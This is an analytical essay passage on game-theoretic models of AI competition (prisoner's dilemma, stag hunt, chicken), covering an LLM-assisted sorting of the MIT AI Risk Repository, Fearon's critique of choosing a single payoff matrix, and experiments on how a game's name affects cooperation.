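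The table also shows why asking the players about their preferences may not work. A player with chicken payoffs gains by posing as one with prisoner's dilemma payoffs, who would never yield. A player with prisoner's dilemma payoffs gains by posing as a stag hunter, since a real stag hunter might then cooperate.

Behaviour is better evidence, but only when one party acts already knowing the other's move. Two developers who both keep their findings secret could be in a prisoner's dilemma, a failed stag hunt or a deadlock, or each could be waiting for the other to go first. If one shares visibly, the other will share too in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. This test can mislead if the parties expect to meet again, because a developer with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma may return a small favour in order to exploit a larger one later.

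### Attempts to sort real cases

Cobben and colleagues had GPT-5.1 sort the 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of AI risks. The model judged that 604 of them, or 37.5 percent, involved strategic interaction between several parties. It could match each of these to any of six games, and chose three on average. It then wrote a story for every match and checked whether the story was realistic and fitted the intended game:

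| Game | Risks matched | Share of the 604 | Stories that passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 501 | 83% | 98% |
| Stag hunt | 485 | 80% | 65% |
| Chicken | 386 | 64% | 98% |
| Pure coordination | 258 | 43% | 70% |
| Battle of the sexes | 149 | 25% | 95% |
| No conflict | 37 | 6% | 76% |

The totals for the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt add up to 986, so the model must have matched at least 382 of the 604 risks to both. The two games call for different remedies, so a reader often can't tell from the model's sorting which remedy to use.

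Part of the overlap comes from instructing the model to "be generous about game fit". The model also received only a category, a subcategory and a description of each risk. A description of an arms race may not reveal whether either side would stop if the other did. Deadlock was not among the six games, so the model could not classify a risk as one where the parties preferred the outcome that worried everyone else.

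Two people checked 30 of the finished stories and gave the same label to 26. But GPT-5.1 had written each story to fit one game, so their agreement shows that the stories were recognizable, not that the model had sorted the original risks correctly. The exercise is good evidence that a short description of an AI risk fits several games, but it doesn't reliably show how common each game is.

The LessWrong reader who judged four of five textbook dilemmas to be better modelled as disputes over terms asked of each case whether the parties met repeatedly, had reputations to protect, could make enforceable contracts and could predict each other's reasoning. The verdict could still depend on whose decision the reader considered. Doping in sport fitted the model of a dispute over terms for the bodies that write the rules but not for the athletes, so the reader first considered giving it half a point,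 then counted it in full.

A different reader could reasonably have counted only the athletes' choice, which would have lowered the score to three out of five. The reader's practical suggestion to split a large commitment into small steps is more useful. Countries can cut a few weapons or some emissions, check that the others have done the same, and continue. This turns a single decision into a series of decisions, and each step gives some evidence of the others' intentions.

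### Fearon's objection to choosing a matrix

Scholars of international relations tried to sort cases this way in the 1980s. Arthur Stein treated nuclear arms talks and the international coffee agreement as prisoner's dilemmas, and product standards and air traffic rules as coordination problems. Fearon argues that this work had difficulty because the theory did not specify how to rank the outcomes for each state. Most of the explanation therefore depended on arguments about what states preferred and what "cooperate" and "defect" meant in each case.

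The same difficulty arises with safety findings. If a developer publishes a result but withholds the code needed to reproduce it, one analyst could call this cooperation and another defection. They would put it in different cells of the matrix and might recommend different remedies. Fearon does credit the problem with leading researchers to look more carefully at how competing groups inside a country shape its preferences.

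Fearon also objects that no two-by-two game represents bargaining well. Real negotiators usually have many possible agreements, make offers and counteroffers over time, and don't know the least that the other side would accept. In the battle of the sexes, there are only two possible agreements, and the players choose once, at the same time, knowing each other's payoffs. Fearon calls such games minimal models of bargaining, and notes that many scholars in his field did not recognize them as models of bargaining. Stephen Krasner, who argued that coordination problems were more common than prisoner's dilemmas, even grouped chicken with the prisoner's dilemma.

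Fearon thinks it is a mistake to ask which kind of problem is more common, because most attempts at cooperation involve both, as in his two-phase model. This is a strong objection to giving a whole negotiation a single label, but a weaker one to using the games to study one part of it at a time, as Fearon himself does with enforcement. He grants that the games may be "heuristically useful for some purposes".

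Cobben and colleagues defend simple games on similar grounds. They argue that richer games are too numerous to list and compare, while a few small ones isolate the conflict between individual and collective interest from the effects of timing, reputation and private information. They concede that their benchmark misses much of what happens in inspections, human oversight of AI and coalitions. For cases with more parties, they suggest studying two at a time and holding the others fixed. That may work for a commons, but it would miss the main problem in a three-way alliance, which is that the third party can respond by luring one of the others away.

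### Why some people start with the prisoner's dilemma

Realists, who emphasize conflict between states in the absence of a world government, accepted that states could coordinate against a shared threat or on telecommunications standards. They argued that cooperation was harder in situations like the prisoner's dilemma, which they considered more common and more fundamental. Anyone who wanted to refute them had to show that states could sustain cooperation in those situations. According to Fearon, this is why the repeated prisoner's dilemma attracted more attention than the other games.

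If it is unclear whether the parties are in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or chicken, it is also safer in practice to prepare for the dilemma. With the payoffs from the first section, a penalty of 1.5 on every defection makes cooperation the dominant strategy in all three games, while assurance alone would solve only the stag hunt. The penalty works by changing the game, so Ken Binmore and other critics are still right that the true dilemma has no cooperative solution.

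The argument depends on someone being able to detect and punish defection. Without that, a party that believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma will defect, even if the game is a stag hunt. A penalty for defecting also does not settle a battle of the sexes. In deadlock it does harm, because both parties would still defect, incur the penalty and end up with 0.5 instead of 2.

### What happens when the game has a name

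Naming a game can change how people play it. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, a paper on public goods games, describes a 1974 experiment in which people cooperated more when told the game represented "international negotiations" than when told it represented "economic bargaining". The best-known test is *The Name of the Game* (2004), in which Liberman and colleagues had American students and Israeli pilots play a repeated prisoner's dilemma called either the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game". The name mattered far more than observers expected, and the players' reputations didn't predict who would cooperate.

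Later results have been mixed. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) lists eleven earlier experiments with labels. Five compared a community label with a financial one and reported the size of the difference:

| People | Game | Rounds | Effect of the community label, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | Prisoner's dilemma | 7 | +34.6 |
| 448 | Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | +18.5 |
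| 204 | Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | +10.7 |
| 93 | Public goods game | 1 | −0.5 |
| 52 | Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | −8.9 |

Liberman and colleagues found the largest effect, but they also had the smallest sample. The average effect across the three single-round dilemmas, weighted by the number of people, is about 14 points. Four other experiments compared a label with no label, and none found a statistically significant difference.

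In *Social framing effects*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) also used their experiment with 448 people to test why the name matters. They called the dilemma either the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game". The name no longer affected cooperation when only one of the two players controlled their own move, or when the players moved in turn. They concluded that the name changes what people expect the other player to do, rather than making them want to cooperate.

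Expectations make no difference to someone in a true prisoner's dilemma, who does best to defect whatever the other player does. If a name changes people's choices by changing their expectations, some of them must prefer to cooperate when the other player does. The experimenters paid them according to a prisoner's dilemma, but by their own preferences they were in something closer to a stag hunt. Even in a laboratory, an outsider cannot tell which game people are playing from the visible payoffs alone.

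*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* also reports a new experiment, in which 188 people in Zurich played in groups of four and each decided how many of 20 points to contribute to a shared fund. Whether the game was called the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game" made no significant difference to contributions in a single round. Over ten rounds with changing groups, people contributed an average of 11.2 points in the "Community Game" and 7.4 in the "Wall Street Game". Most of the effect came from people who had shown in a separate test that they cared about others' earnings. However, each name had only two sessions, and people in the same session influenced each other, so chance events early on may explain part of the gap.

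A community label can also backfire. In *Social framing effects in leadership by example*, Cartwright and Drouvelis (2024) ran an experiment where leaders contributed before followers. Both groups gave the least when the game was called the "Community" game and the leaders "first movers". In an earlier working paper, *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), the effect of the name disappeared once the analysis controlled for what players expected of each other.

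Subtler cues seem to have less effect. An American study of 56 people reported that unscrambling sentences with words about cooperation or competition changed how people named and played a neutrally described dilemma. Belaus, Reyna and Freidin (2018), in *Testing the effect of cooperative/competitive priming on the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, repeated the study with 346 Argentine students and found no significant effect on the names they chose or how they played. The students also rated how well different names suited the game on a scale from 1 to 9. Cooperative names such as "Community" averaged about 5 and competitive ones such as "Battle" about 4, so neither kind seemed an obvious fit.

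If a game's name affects behavior mainly by changing what players expect of each other, telling officials that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma could make them less confident that a rival would hold back. That would do the most harm if the race were really a stag hunt. The experiments can't show how large the effect would be, since officials have more information and far more at stake than people playing for small sums in a laboratory.
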